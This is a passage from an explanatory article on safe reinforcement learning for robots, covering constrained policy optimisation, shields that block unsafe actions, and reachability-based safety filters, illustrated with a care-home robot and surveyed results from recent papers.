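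Their analysis does not cover exploring an unknown environment. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds exploration and, in the finite case, reduces the required number of episodes from the order of $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ to $1/\varepsilon^6$. The paper assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with some margin. For large problems, it also assumes that suitable features describe the environment. Its experiment uses a small synthetic problem, which is far simpler than a corridor full of residents.

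### Limiting every update

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to come close to satisfying the limit. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ and record rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the advantage of each action, which is how much more reward or cost it leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state.
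3. Among all policies close to $\pi_k$, pick the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost stays within $d$. "Close" means that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two policies choose actions, is at most $\delta$.
4. If no nearby policy satisfies the limit, ignore the reward and take the step that lowers the cost.

The estimates in step 3 come from states that the old policy visited, while the new one may end up elsewhere. The theorem bounds the resulting error. If the new policy solves step 3 exactly, then

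$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state.

The second term can be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, the policy may exceed the limit by up to 140. But if each step's cost is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total cost above 100, so in this case every policy satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably stays within the limit if the starting policy does, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

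The theorem also assumes exact averages and an exact solution of step 3. The implemented version of CPO uses sampled data and approximates the reward and cost by straight lines. To compensate, it constrains a larger cost that includes a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. With this change, CPO kept simulated robots close to the limit, more steadily than a Lagrangian method did. The networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

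CPO did not keep this advantage in later tests. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced a larger set of simulated tasks, including 18 benchmark environments whose layout changes at the start of every episode, so that an agent cannot memorise a safe path. To their surprise, Ray and colleagues found that CPO performed poorly on these tasks compared with Lagrangian methods, which have no comparable theorem about each update. Achiam co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced CPO. A bound this loose is evidently little help in predicting which algorithm will break its limit less often.

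### Counting the harm done while learning

Ray and colleagues recommend three measurements: the final policy's reward, its cost, and the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training. A method can do very well on the first two and very badly on the third. An agent that trains for ten million steps at 25 contacts per thousand steps touches people 250,000 times before training ends. Later benchmarks continue this line of work. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such suite, which Lu and colleagues still used for their 2026 experiments.

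If the robot learns in the building itself, the limit has to hold from the first episode. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, with high probability, their method keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. The method samples many models of how the robot might move, all consistent with the data so far, and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays below a slightly stricter limit in every model. As the robot collects more data, the models differ less and more policies meet this condition.

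For this guarantee to hold, the designer must supply an initial model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy must be safe under every model within that bound. Vignola and colleagues argue that some such knowledge is unavoidable, because without it nobody can certify even the first policy. In tests in simulation and on real robot hardware, they found that far fewer sampled models than the theorem requires were enough to obtain safe policies. The theorem still limits only an average for each episode.

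### From averages to single steps

Averaging over only the worst runs can tighten the limit. In the first section, a robot that touched someone for one step in every tenth shift had the same expected cost as one that touched someone for a hundred steps in one shift out of a thousand. Averaged over the worst 1% of shifts, the first robot's cost is 1 and the second's is 10. *TRC* (2023) limits this average, called conditional value at risk, instead of the ordinary average.

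State-wise constraints go further by applying at every step, like the strictest limits in the first section. Those limits allowed zero cost per step, but Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer choose any threshold $w$. If the cost is the robot's speed within a metre of a person, for example, $w$ could be 0.3 metres per second.

An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost of a run to stay within a budget $d$ with probability 1. The agent can track the unspent budget $z$ as part of its state, with $z_0 = d$ and $z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t$, where $z$ must never fall below zero. This suits harms that build up gradually, such as blocking doorways. If the budget is 60 seconds of blocking per shift, the robot can become more careful as it runs out. But a single collision with a cost of 1 would exceed a budget of 0.02. The constraint would therefore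 forbid both routes from the kitchen, because either could lead to a collision, and the robot would need a third option, such as waiting until the corridor is empty.

Training with a stricter limit does not guarantee that the limit will be met. Zhao and colleagues list three methods, one of them Lagrangian, that train a single network towards state-wise safety, and they report no theoretical guarantee for any of them. Methods that keep every step safe during training usually need more information. For example, *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alters unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. This method requires equations for the robot's motion and, for its full guarantee, a perfect model. The next two sections cover such safety layers.

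### Robots that take instructions

A vision-language-action model is a large network that receives camera images and an instruction, such as "fetch the mug", and outputs robot actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to such a model in *SafeVLA*. They trained it in simulated homes from a collection of 150,000 generated interiors and assigned a cost of 1 to each violation of a safety rule. The rules cover five hazards: getting stuck in narrow corners, hitting obstacles that are no longer in view, damaging fragile objects, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

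The table compares the result with FLaRe, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning without safety limits. Cost is the average total per episode.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

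The total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%, and the robot succeeded slightly more often. This is strong evidence that constrained training can make a large robot policy much safer without making it useless. However, the remaining cost is far from zero, at about eight units per episode on the hardest task, and the five hazards do not include a person.

A success rate can also include episodes with violations. Tayal and Nambi (2026) reran SafeVLA in *ShieldVLA* and counted an episode as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. By this measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of the find-and-pick-up episodes. It was also less safe in rooms that looked different from those in training. When they changed the lighting in a separate navigation task, its average cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7, about the same as the 22.2 of a policy trained without any limit and tested under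 normal lighting.

Tayal and Nambi attribute part of the problem to the single penalty weight, which burdens the policy even where there is no danger. Their method trains a second network to estimate whether there is any safe way to continue from the current situation. Where the network estimates that there is, the policy learns from reward alone. Elsewhere, it learns only to get back to safety. The average safety cost on the find-and-pick-up task fell from 9.0 to 5.5, and the share of clean successes rose to 49%. All of these tests were run in simulation.

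Other researchers question whether retraining is the right way to impose safety limits. *VLSA* (2025) argues that retraining is expensive and usually makes safety one more objective to trade off. It proposes a separate layer that enforces constraints while the robot acts. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) leaves SafeVLA's trained networks unchanged and checks whether candidate actions are predicted to be safe and whether the task can still be completed. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constrained training but runs the trials in a video model that predicts what the camera would see and how likely a collision is.

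Results on physical robots are rarer. Ding and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to assemble gears, then ran it on a real robot without further training. They report more successful assemblies and lower peak contact forces. The test shows that a limit learned in a simulator can carry over to real contact, although gears are easier to simulate than people.

### When a network estimates the cost

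The main argument for constrained reinforcement learning is that it requires little. The Lagrangian method needs a way to score harm after it has happened, but it doesn't need equations for the robot or the people around it. It works with ordinary training algorithms, which is why Zhang and colleagues could apply it to a large network whose only inputs are images and the robot's joint positions. The finished policy also runs without any extra component.

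Some critics argue that constraints only move the difficulty from choosing the reward to choosing the cost, since a badly chosen cost is just as dangerous. Ray and colleagues concede that someone has to specify the cost, but point out that a rule against striking people stays the same whatever task the robot performs. Designers can also learn the cost from human judgements, as a later section discusses.

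A more serious difficulty is that training can only estimate the expected harm from a limited number of trials, and serious harm is rare. If the robot always takes the fast route, with its risk of 0.04, there is a 13% chance that 50 trips will pass without a collision. The penalty for collisions then falls, even though the policy's risk is twice the limit. If the limit were one injury in a million trips, almost every batch would contain no injuries, and the penalty would stay at zero until somebody was hurt. Designers therefore tend to limit something more frequent, such as coming too close to a person. They assume that few close approaches also mean few injuries, but training does not test this.

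Most methods also train a critic, a network that predicts the future cost of an action. Training searches for policies with a low predicted cost and may find ones whose cost the critic underestimates, so the critic's errors matter more than they would if its predictions didn't influence the choice of policy. Zhao and colleagues' method reached zero violations in several benchmarks after training, but they note that a formal guarantee would require a perfect critic, and it is hard to prove that a critic is perfect. Tayal and Nambi present their safety results as purely empirical for the same reason.

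Convergence theorems do not close this gap for large networks. Ding and colleagues prove that their training settles near a solution, but they assume that the estimates of the direction of improvement are correct on average, apart from a bounded error. They also assume much of what a safety engineer would want to know, namely that the idealised training process can settle only at points where the limit holds. Engineers can avoid the critic by freezing the finished policy and counting its collisions on new trips, but for rare injuries this requires the millions of trial hours described in the previous section.

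## How does a shield block unsafe actions, and what must it know?

A shield lets an action through only if it is safe according to a model of the robot's surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a safety rule and a coarse model with finitely many states, which lists how the surroundings might change next but needs no probabilities. Before learning starts, an algorithm finds the actions that could lead to a violation that no later action can prevent.

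### A corridor with one resident

Suppose the care-home robot drives along a corridor of ten cells, numbered from the kitchen end, and cannot reverse. Cells 1, 4, 7 and 10 have doorways beside them deep enough for the robot to pull into. A resident is walking towards it. In each step, the robot moves forward one cell, waits, or pulls into a doorway next to it. Then the resident either walks one cell towards the robot or stands still. A state is bad if both are in the same cell.

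Let (2, 5) stand for the state with the robot in cell 2 and the resident in cell 5. The algorithm works backwards from the bad states:

1. Mark every bad state.
2. Mark every other state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, depending on what the resident does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

Between the first two doorways, the first round marks (2, 3) and (3, 4), because the robot risks contact there whether it moves forward or waits. The second round adds (2, 4) and (3, 5), the third (2, 5) and the fourth (2, 6). The shield then allows an action only if it leads to an unmarked state whatever the resident does. For a robot in cell 1, this gives the following list.

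| Resident in cell | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | forward, wait, pull in |
| 3 to 7 | wait, pull in |
| 2 | pull in |

When the resident is in cell 7, five empty cells lie between the resident and the robot, and they cannot collide before the third step. The shield still keeps the robot where it is, because if the robot moved forward and the resident kept walking, they would meet before the robot could pull into the next doorway.

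Alshiekh and colleagues apply the same algorithm to a 100-litre water tank. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Their game between the controller and the tank has 602 states, and they computed the shield in less than a second.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

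A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions before it chooses. When the resident is in cell 6, the policy can only wait or pull in. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces a forbidden choice with a safe action, such as waiting. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) points out that a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can use such lists, while a post-shield works with any algorithm. A post-shield can also be added to a finished policy without retraining it. However, its corrections can bias learning, because the policy proposes one action and then observes the result of another.

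Both versions need the current state as input. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, an agent played the submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images alone, but its shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen from the game's simulator. A care-home robot's shield would have to get the residents' locations from fallible sensors or a perception network, because it would have no simulator to read them from.

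The model also has to be small. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state explicitly, so it only works for small state spaces. A floor of 1,000 cells with one robot and five residents has about $10^{18}$ states. Designers therefore leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the trays the robot carries. They could also compute a separate million-state shield for each resident, but two residents approaching from opposite directions might leave the robot with no action that both shields allow. The grid is also a simplification, since real motion is continuous. The safety filters in the next section deal with continuous motion directly.

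### What a classical shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties, the first of which is correctness. If the surroundings behave as modeled, no violation ever happens, during or after learning, and the shield always leaves at least one action available. This is the strictest kind of guarantee described in the first section, and it holds for every policy, including one that picks actions at random.

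The second property is minimal interference. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, the action might lead to a violation whatever the agent does next. The shield therefore never interferes with a policy that is safe in every environment the model allows, but it may interfere with a policy that is safe only because this particular resident always steps aside.

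Both properties depend on the model. Suppose the shield allows the robot to leave cell 1 while the resident is in cell 8, and the resident then hurries forward two cells, a move the model excludes. The new state is (2, 6), from which the robot no longer has a guaranteed way to avoid a collision.

The engineer could change the model so that residents may move two cells in any step. A resident could then cover six cells while the robot drives to the next doorway, so the robot could safely set off only if the resident started in cell 11 or beyond. Because the corridor has only ten cells, the shield would keep the robot at the first doorway whenever a resident was ahead of it, even if residents rarely hurry.

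### Limiting the risk of each action

A probabilistic shield avoids this standstill by accepting a small risk. Its model gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of a later violation if the robot takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible from then on:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

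where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky ones. Other versions, known as δ-shields, compare an action's risk with that of the safest action available.

These rules limit each decision but not the whole run, and small risks per step add up over a shift, as in the first section. The formula assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible after the current step, but at the next step the shield lets it take another risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that δ-shields therefore give no overall guarantee. (An MDP is a Markov decision process.)

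### Why no shield can keep both properties

Heck and colleagues also prove more generally that if the permitted probability of a violation lies strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems for which no shield can both enforce the limit on every policy and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their five-state example is easy to adapt to the care home.

A lift takes the robot to the east or west wing with equal probability. Each wing has a careful route, which never ends in a collision, and a reckless route, which always does. The probability of a collision may be at most 50%. A policy that takes the reckless route in only one wing, whether east or west, just meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both wings always collides.

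Suppose the robot arrives in the east wing and chooses the reckless route. The shield has no record of what the policy would have done in the west wing. If the shield blocks the route, it interferes with the safe policy that is reckless only in the east. If it allows the route, it has to block the reckless route in the west wing, which interferes with the safe policy that is reckless only there. The same argument works with less extreme numbers, such as a 2% risk on each reckless route and a limit of 1%.

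A designer can still keep one of the two properties in full:

- **An optimistic shield** assumes that the policy would have been as careful as possible on all the paths it didn't take. It adds up the extra risk on the current path and intervenes only when the total exceeds what the limit leaves over. It never blocks a safe policy. In the example it allows both reckless routes, so a reckless robot always collides.
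- **A pessimistic shield** assumes that the policy would have been as reckless as possible on the other paths. It always enforces the limit, but in the example it blocks both reckless routes.
- **A saturated shield** also enforces the limit, and it is so permissive that it could not allow one more policy without breaking it. In the example, it might allow the reckless route in the east wing and block it in the west.

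Most problems have many saturated shields. In the two-wing example, each $p$ between 0 and 1 gives a shield that allows the reckless route with probability up to $p$ in the east wing and up to $1-p$ in the west. All of these shields satisfy the same limit, but $p$ determines which residents bear the risk, so someone has to choose $p$ on other grounds. A later section describes fairness shields, which track how decisions affect different groups.

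### What the safer shields cost

Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, so they approximate one. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the policy's earlier choices. They add each choice to the shield if even the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice early in the log can use up allowed risk that a more useful later choice needs.

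In an online version, the shield collects the log while the agent works. It blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. This delay is necessary because a shield that updated during an episode could allow the reckless route in whichever wing the robot reached.

The table shows some of their results for policies trained only for reward, with a limit of 20% on the probability of harm. Each entry gives the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed, then the resulting probability of harm. Harm means a fall into a pit, a drone crash or an empty battery.

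| Task | Harm without a shield | Classical shield | δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2%; 0% | 74%; 12.5% | 97%; 12.5% |
| Drone delivery, smaller | 24.0% | 21%; 0% | 100%; 24.0% | 66%; 20.0% |
| Drone delivery, larger | 91.2% | 16%; 0% | 92%; 13.9% | 74%; 20.0% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77%; 0% | 100%; 47.9% | 91%; 9.7% |

In the slippery corridor, the classical shield blocked 98% of the actions chosen by a policy that already satisfied the limit. The δ-shield never intervened on two tasks, and the policy broke the limit on both. On the larger drone task, the δ-shield was safe and more permissive than the shield built from a log, but nobody could have predicted this from its threshold. The optimistic shield had no advantage over the δ-shield in these tests, and the pessimistic shield was overly cautious, much like the classical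 shield.

Computing time is hardly an obstacle on problems of this size. Even the slowest shield checked about 700 choices per second, and the care-home robot makes only ten per second. In most cases, a shield built from a log came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. But Heck and colleagues assume the designer knows all the transition probabilities exactly.

### When the probabilities are estimates

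Nobody knows the exact probability that a resident will step towards the robot, but an engineer can estimate it from observations. If residents did so in 80 of 200 observations, the estimate is 40%. A shield built on such estimates can fail because of sampling error. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shields of this kind often broke the required limit when the samples were small or moderate.

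Their own shield uses an interval for each probability, here roughly 33% to 47%, and assumes the worst values within the intervals. They set the confidence so that there is at least a 95% probability that every interval contains its true value. If every interval does, any policy that follows the shield keeps the probability of a violation within the limit, both during and after learning. This guarantee is weaker than the classical one because it permits some violations and has up to a 5% chance of not applying.

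They also prove that, under certain conditions, the shield admits every policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the intervals. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because their shield has more information. The policy has to specify in advance how it divides its remaining risk among the possible next states. In the two-wing example, it has to allocate its risk to the east wing, the west wing, or partly to each before the lift opens. From this division, the shield can determine how much risk the policy could have taken in the other wing. The disadvantage is that this shield doesn't work with an existing policy that doesn't specify how it divides its risk.

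The intervals also require a lot of data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state, and in one task the smaller samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. They sampled from a simulator, which is reasonable for *Pacman*, but collecting the same data in a real corridor would mean repeatedly driving at residents. Counting also cannot prove that an event is impossible, because a rare event may not appear in the samples. The method must therefore be given either the set of possible transitions or a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition.

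### Learning the model during training

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities while the agent explores and compute the shield from these estimates. They have to decide when to recompute the shield and how much exploration to allow. If the shield blocks every uncertain action, the agent never collects the data needed to learn which actions are safe.

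Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, settle this conflict in favour of exploration. Their method needs no prior model. It builds an automaton, a simple state machine, from the agent's experience and merges situations that have led to similar results. The shield can then block an action that the agent has never tried in the current situation if it turned out badly in a similar one. It allows other untried actions. This significantly reduced undesired events in training, but it doesn't guarantee safety, since the first accident of a new kind can still happen.

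*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a backup policy instead of a fixed safe action. A task policy learns to earn reward, while the backup policy learns to avoid violations. Whenever the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the robot takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. If the estimate exceeds the risk allowed for that step, the backup policy acts instead. If the probability of a violation may be at most 5% over an episode of 100 steps, the simplest rule allows 0.05% per step. Because these allowances add up to no more than the limit, the episode stays within it whatever the task policy proposes. This holds only if the estimates are correct and the backup policy is safe enough at the start.

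How much of the guarantee remains depends on where the estimates come from:

- **Known probabilities.** The limit holds from the first episode.
- **Probabilities estimated from counts.** The limit holds with high probability, but only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. With 100 states, a horizon of ten steps and a tolerated error of 0.01, the formula calls for something like 100 million visits to each pair of state and action, before constants and logarithms. The guarantee does not cover the learning that comes before.
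- **No model, only learned estimates of the risk.** The policy converges to a safe one as training continues indefinitely, so the theorem says nothing definite about any particular day.
- **A neural network that predicts what happens next.** The limit holds only if the network's predictions are accurate enough, which nobody can verify for a camera-driven robot.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, also do without a model and give the agent a risk budget that it carries from step to step. A critic, as in the previous section, estimates the lowest future cost after each action. When the policy's planned mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic considers safest. If the initial budget is $x_0$, the costs have a discount factor of $\gamma$, and the critic's error is at most $\Delta$ for every action in every state, then

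$$\text{expected discounted cost} \;\le\; x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of only 0.05, the second term is 10, which equals the whole cost limit in four of the six tasks tested. The guarantee also covers only the average. The measured results were much better than the bound suggests. In simulated running tasks, the average cost stayed under the limit throughout training, and in the hardest navigation task it came close to the limit without clearly breaking it. These are good experimental results, but no one can measure the largest error of a neural critic over all possible states.

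Some shields look only one or a few steps ahead, which would not have been enough in the corridor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends such a shield to options, which are courses of action lasting several steps, such as driving to the next doorway. A learned critic estimates the probability that the robot will complete the whole option safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training with this shield was considerably safer than with the step-by-step shield, and task performance was about the same.

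### Effects on learning speed and reward

Shields have often sped up learning in small worlds, even though they remove options. Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for two grid worlds in 0.6 and 2 seconds, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster than the unshielded ones. This is partly because an agent can learn about several actions from one correction. If the agent ranks three actions and the shield rejects them all, the agent can update its estimates for four actions after a single step. In the grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented the specified violations and left the score unchanged.

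Pranger and Könighofer report a larger difference on a grid where an adversary patrols. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 when the adversary caught it. With a shield that allowed no risk, it quickly learned to reach the goal. Over five runs, the unshielded agent on average did not learn to avoid the adversary and was caught more and more often. Because the shield already handled avoidance, the shielded agent only had to learn the route. However, the shield's model was exactly right because the software generated it from the grid itself, and a care home can't be modeled that exactly.

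The design of the shield also affects the reward. Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG, with known probabilities, to ProbShield, which also requires the policy to distribute a risk budget over the possible next states. On a grid with coloured bombs and a required safety of 99%, RECREG earned a reward of 26.3 and its measured safety was 99.7%, while ProbShield earned 19.0 and its measured safety was 98.5%. On a media-streaming task with a required safety of 96%, RECREG earned −21.4 with 95.1% measured safety, and ProbShield earned −26.0 with 99.0%. They attribute the two small safety shortfalls to sampling error, and ProbShield's lower rewards to its large set of possible budget choices, which makes it harder to train.

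### Does a shielded agent learn caution?

A common objection is that a shielded agent never learns to be careful and will fail if someone removes the shield. This is correct for one common design, a post-shield described by Alshiekh and colleagues, which credits the agent's proposal with the reward of the action that replaced it. If the robot proposes to drive at a resident and the shield makes it wait, the robot learns that proposing to drive at the resident earns the reward for waiting. Unsafe proposals can therefore remain part of the best policy indefinitely.

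The agent can instead receive a penalty for each rejected proposal. RECREG gives rejected actions a value of zero in a setting where rewards are never negative, so the task policy learns to prefer permitted actions that earn a reward. Goodall and Belardinelli also want to keep the policy from proposing an unsafe, high-reward action long after the shield has begun to block it, which may happen if the shield wrongly allowed the action early in training. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even with penalties, unsafe actions may remain in the final policy, and they conclude that the shield has to stay active after training, though they did not test what happens without it.

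Keeping the shield on is a reasonable answer because its checks take little computation, but it does not help when the shield's model is wrong. When the hurrying resident brings about the state (2, 6), the robot has had no chance to learn what to do there, because the shield had always kept it out of that state. Penalizing the robot for rejected proposals would not have taught it either, because the shield had approved the move that led there. The robot would need practice in such states, for example in a simulator where residents sometimes move faster than the shield's model allows.

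## Can a learning robot be kept from injuring the people around it?

The corridor shield divided space into cells and time into steps, but a real robot moves continuously and cannot stop instantly. A safety filter is a shield for this kind of motion. It receives the policy's command, such as a speed or a joint movement, and changes it only as much as is needed for safety.

Engineers build safety filters mainly from three tools. Reachability analysis finds every place a person or robot could occupy in the next moments. A control barrier function turns a rule about safe positions into a limit on the current command. A verified fallback controller, usually one that brakes to a stop, takes over when the filter cannot verify that the policy's command is safe. Engineers can use these tools to prove that a moving robot will not strike anyone, but the proofs depend mainly on an assumed top speed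 for people and on knowing where the people are.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

The dining-room calculation in the first section assumed that the robot brakes the instant a resident steps forward. In practice, the sensors, the computer and the brakes all take time. Let $v_r$ be the robot's speed, $v_h$ the person's top speed, $a$ the robot's braking rate and $t$ its reaction time. The free space it needs is

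$$d = \Big(v_r t + \frac{v_r^2}{2a}\Big) + v_h\Big(t + \frac{v_r}{a}\Big).$$

The first bracket is the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the rest is the distance the person can cover in that time. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared give the following distances.

| Robot speed | Person walks at up to 1 m/s | Person moves at up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
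| 0.5 m/s | 0.6 m | 1.1 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.2 m | 1.9 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.6 m | 3.8 m |

The reaction time alone raises the distance from the two metres in the first section to 2.6. If the engineer also allows for residents who hurry, the robot needs 3.8 metres. With only one metre free, it may travel no faster than about 0.46 metres per second. Brakes twice as strong would reduce the 3.8 metres to 2.3, but they might also spill the soup.

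### Every place a person could be

Reachability analysis extends this calculation to three dimensions and to bodies with moving parts. A system's reachable set contains every state it could reach within a given time, under any movement or disturbance the engineer allows for. If the engineer assumes only a top speed for a hand, the hand's reachable set is a ball around its measured position. At a top speed of 2 metres per second, the ball's radius after 0.3 seconds is 60 centimetres plus the largest possible measurement error.

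Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so engineers compute larger sets that are sure to contain them. The larger sets can make the robot stop unnecessarily, but they cannot cause a possible collision to go undetected.

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis can find all the states from which a system can stay safe, whatever their shape, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the practical limit at about four. An arm with six joints has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint. A grid with 100 values per variable would have $10^8$ points for four variables and $10^{24}$ for twelve. Set-based methods instead follow simple shapes forward in time. For most shapes, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables, so these methods are fast enough to run while the robot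 moves.

### A robot arm that stops before contact

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff built such a filter for a six-joint arm that shares a workbench with a person. The policy observes the arm's joints, its goal, and the positions of the person's wrists and head relative to the tip of the robot arm. Every 200 milliseconds it chooses a new target for each joint, at most 0.4 radians (23 degrees) away. The filter checks the motion every 4 milliseconds, so it can react about 50 times before the policy chooses again.

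The filter encloses the person's body in capsules, which are cylinders with a half-sphere at each end. These capsules cover everywhere the body could be before the arm stops, assuming no body joint moves faster than 2 metres per second. This figure comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how close safeguards may be to a machine. Other capsules enclose the space that each link of the arm will sweep through. Checking whether two capsules overlap is fast, because they overlap exactly when the distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii.

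The proof works step by step:

1. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe.
2. The filter plans one short step towards the policy's target, followed by a full stop along the same path.
3. It checks whether any capsule of the arm could meet a capsule of the person before the arm is at rest.
4. If none could, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

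Every approved step comes with an approved way to stop, so the arm always has a safe option. This guarantee holds for any policy, as a classical shield's does.

The arm's joints normally accelerate at up to 2 radians per second squared, but the emergency stop may slow them at up to 10. Under these limits, a joint at its top speed of 2 radians per second needs a little over 0.2 seconds to stop. A hand can move about 45 centimetres in that time, so the filter has to stop a fast-moving arm when a person comes within roughly that distance.

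The guarantee requires the robot to stop completely before any collision with a person could occur. The person may still walk into the motionless arm, which counts as safe under the guarantee. This corresponds to speed and separation monitoring, a protective method in the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, which Thumm and Althoff cite in a 2021 draft.

### What the experiments added

Thumm and Althoff tested the filter in simulation with a motion-capture recording of a person who walks up to the bench and works with a wrench. They varied the person's position by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and the start of the movement by up to a second. Each policy trained for at most 600,000 steps.

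In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. It struck the person in about 20% of episodes without the filter and in none with it. Both policies ended with a success rate of about 65%, although the unfiltered one learned slightly faster. In about 10% of episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm. The remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the goal.

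In the second experiment, the person stood on the arm's shortest path. The unfiltered arm hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later. It never learned to reach the goal, because each collision ended the episode before the arm could find a way round the person. The filtered arm learned to go round. A filter can therefore help a policy learn, as the shields in small grid worlds did, by keeping early mistakes from ending the episode.

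The absence of collisions in these tests is weak evidence by itself, since the person always repeated the same recorded movement. The proof is much stronger because it covers every movement up to 2 metres per second. It does not cover faster movements, such as a stumble, and it assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly and that the sensors locate the person's joints within a known error.

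### Fewer emergency stops

A robot that keeps braking hard is unpleasant to work beside and slow to finish its task. One possible remedy is to penalise the policy for each emergency stop. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found this penalty hard to set. In one simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 changed nothing, while a penalty of 0.1 taught the robot to avoid stops above all else and neglect its task.

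Two versions of the method check the policy's whole action, and a stop at its end, before the robot begins it. The original filter approves only the next few milliseconds and may have to brake halfway through the action. If the new check fails, one version tries random alternatives until one passes. The other looks for the furthest point towards the policy's target that the robot can reach without a possible conflict. If the search finds nothing, the robot takes a neutral action, such as staying where it is, and the original filter still protects the person.

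In a simulated task with a person and a robot arm, the original filter intervened in 2.5% of steps, or about ten times in a full episode of 400 steps. Both new versions reduced this to around 0.25%, with little or no loss in performance. A constrained policy with a limit on interventions did not match these results, even after exhaustive tuning. Thumm and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real six-joint arm, where the new checks made its movements smoother. They report collision and intervention figures only for the simulations.

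A verified stop protects people only where a stationary robot is harmless. In one of the researchers' other tasks, the robot had to touch the right button among several, and a button could become the wrong one while the robot was touching it. Standing still would then break the rule against touching a wrong button, so the researchers left that rule out of the filter. Stopping was similarly a problem when the delivery robot halted in front of Mark Chaney's mobility scooter.

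### A limit on the present command

Reachability analysis checks a planned movement. A control barrier function gives a formula for correcting the present command. The engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in safe states $x$ and negative elsewhere. Suppose the robot moves according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

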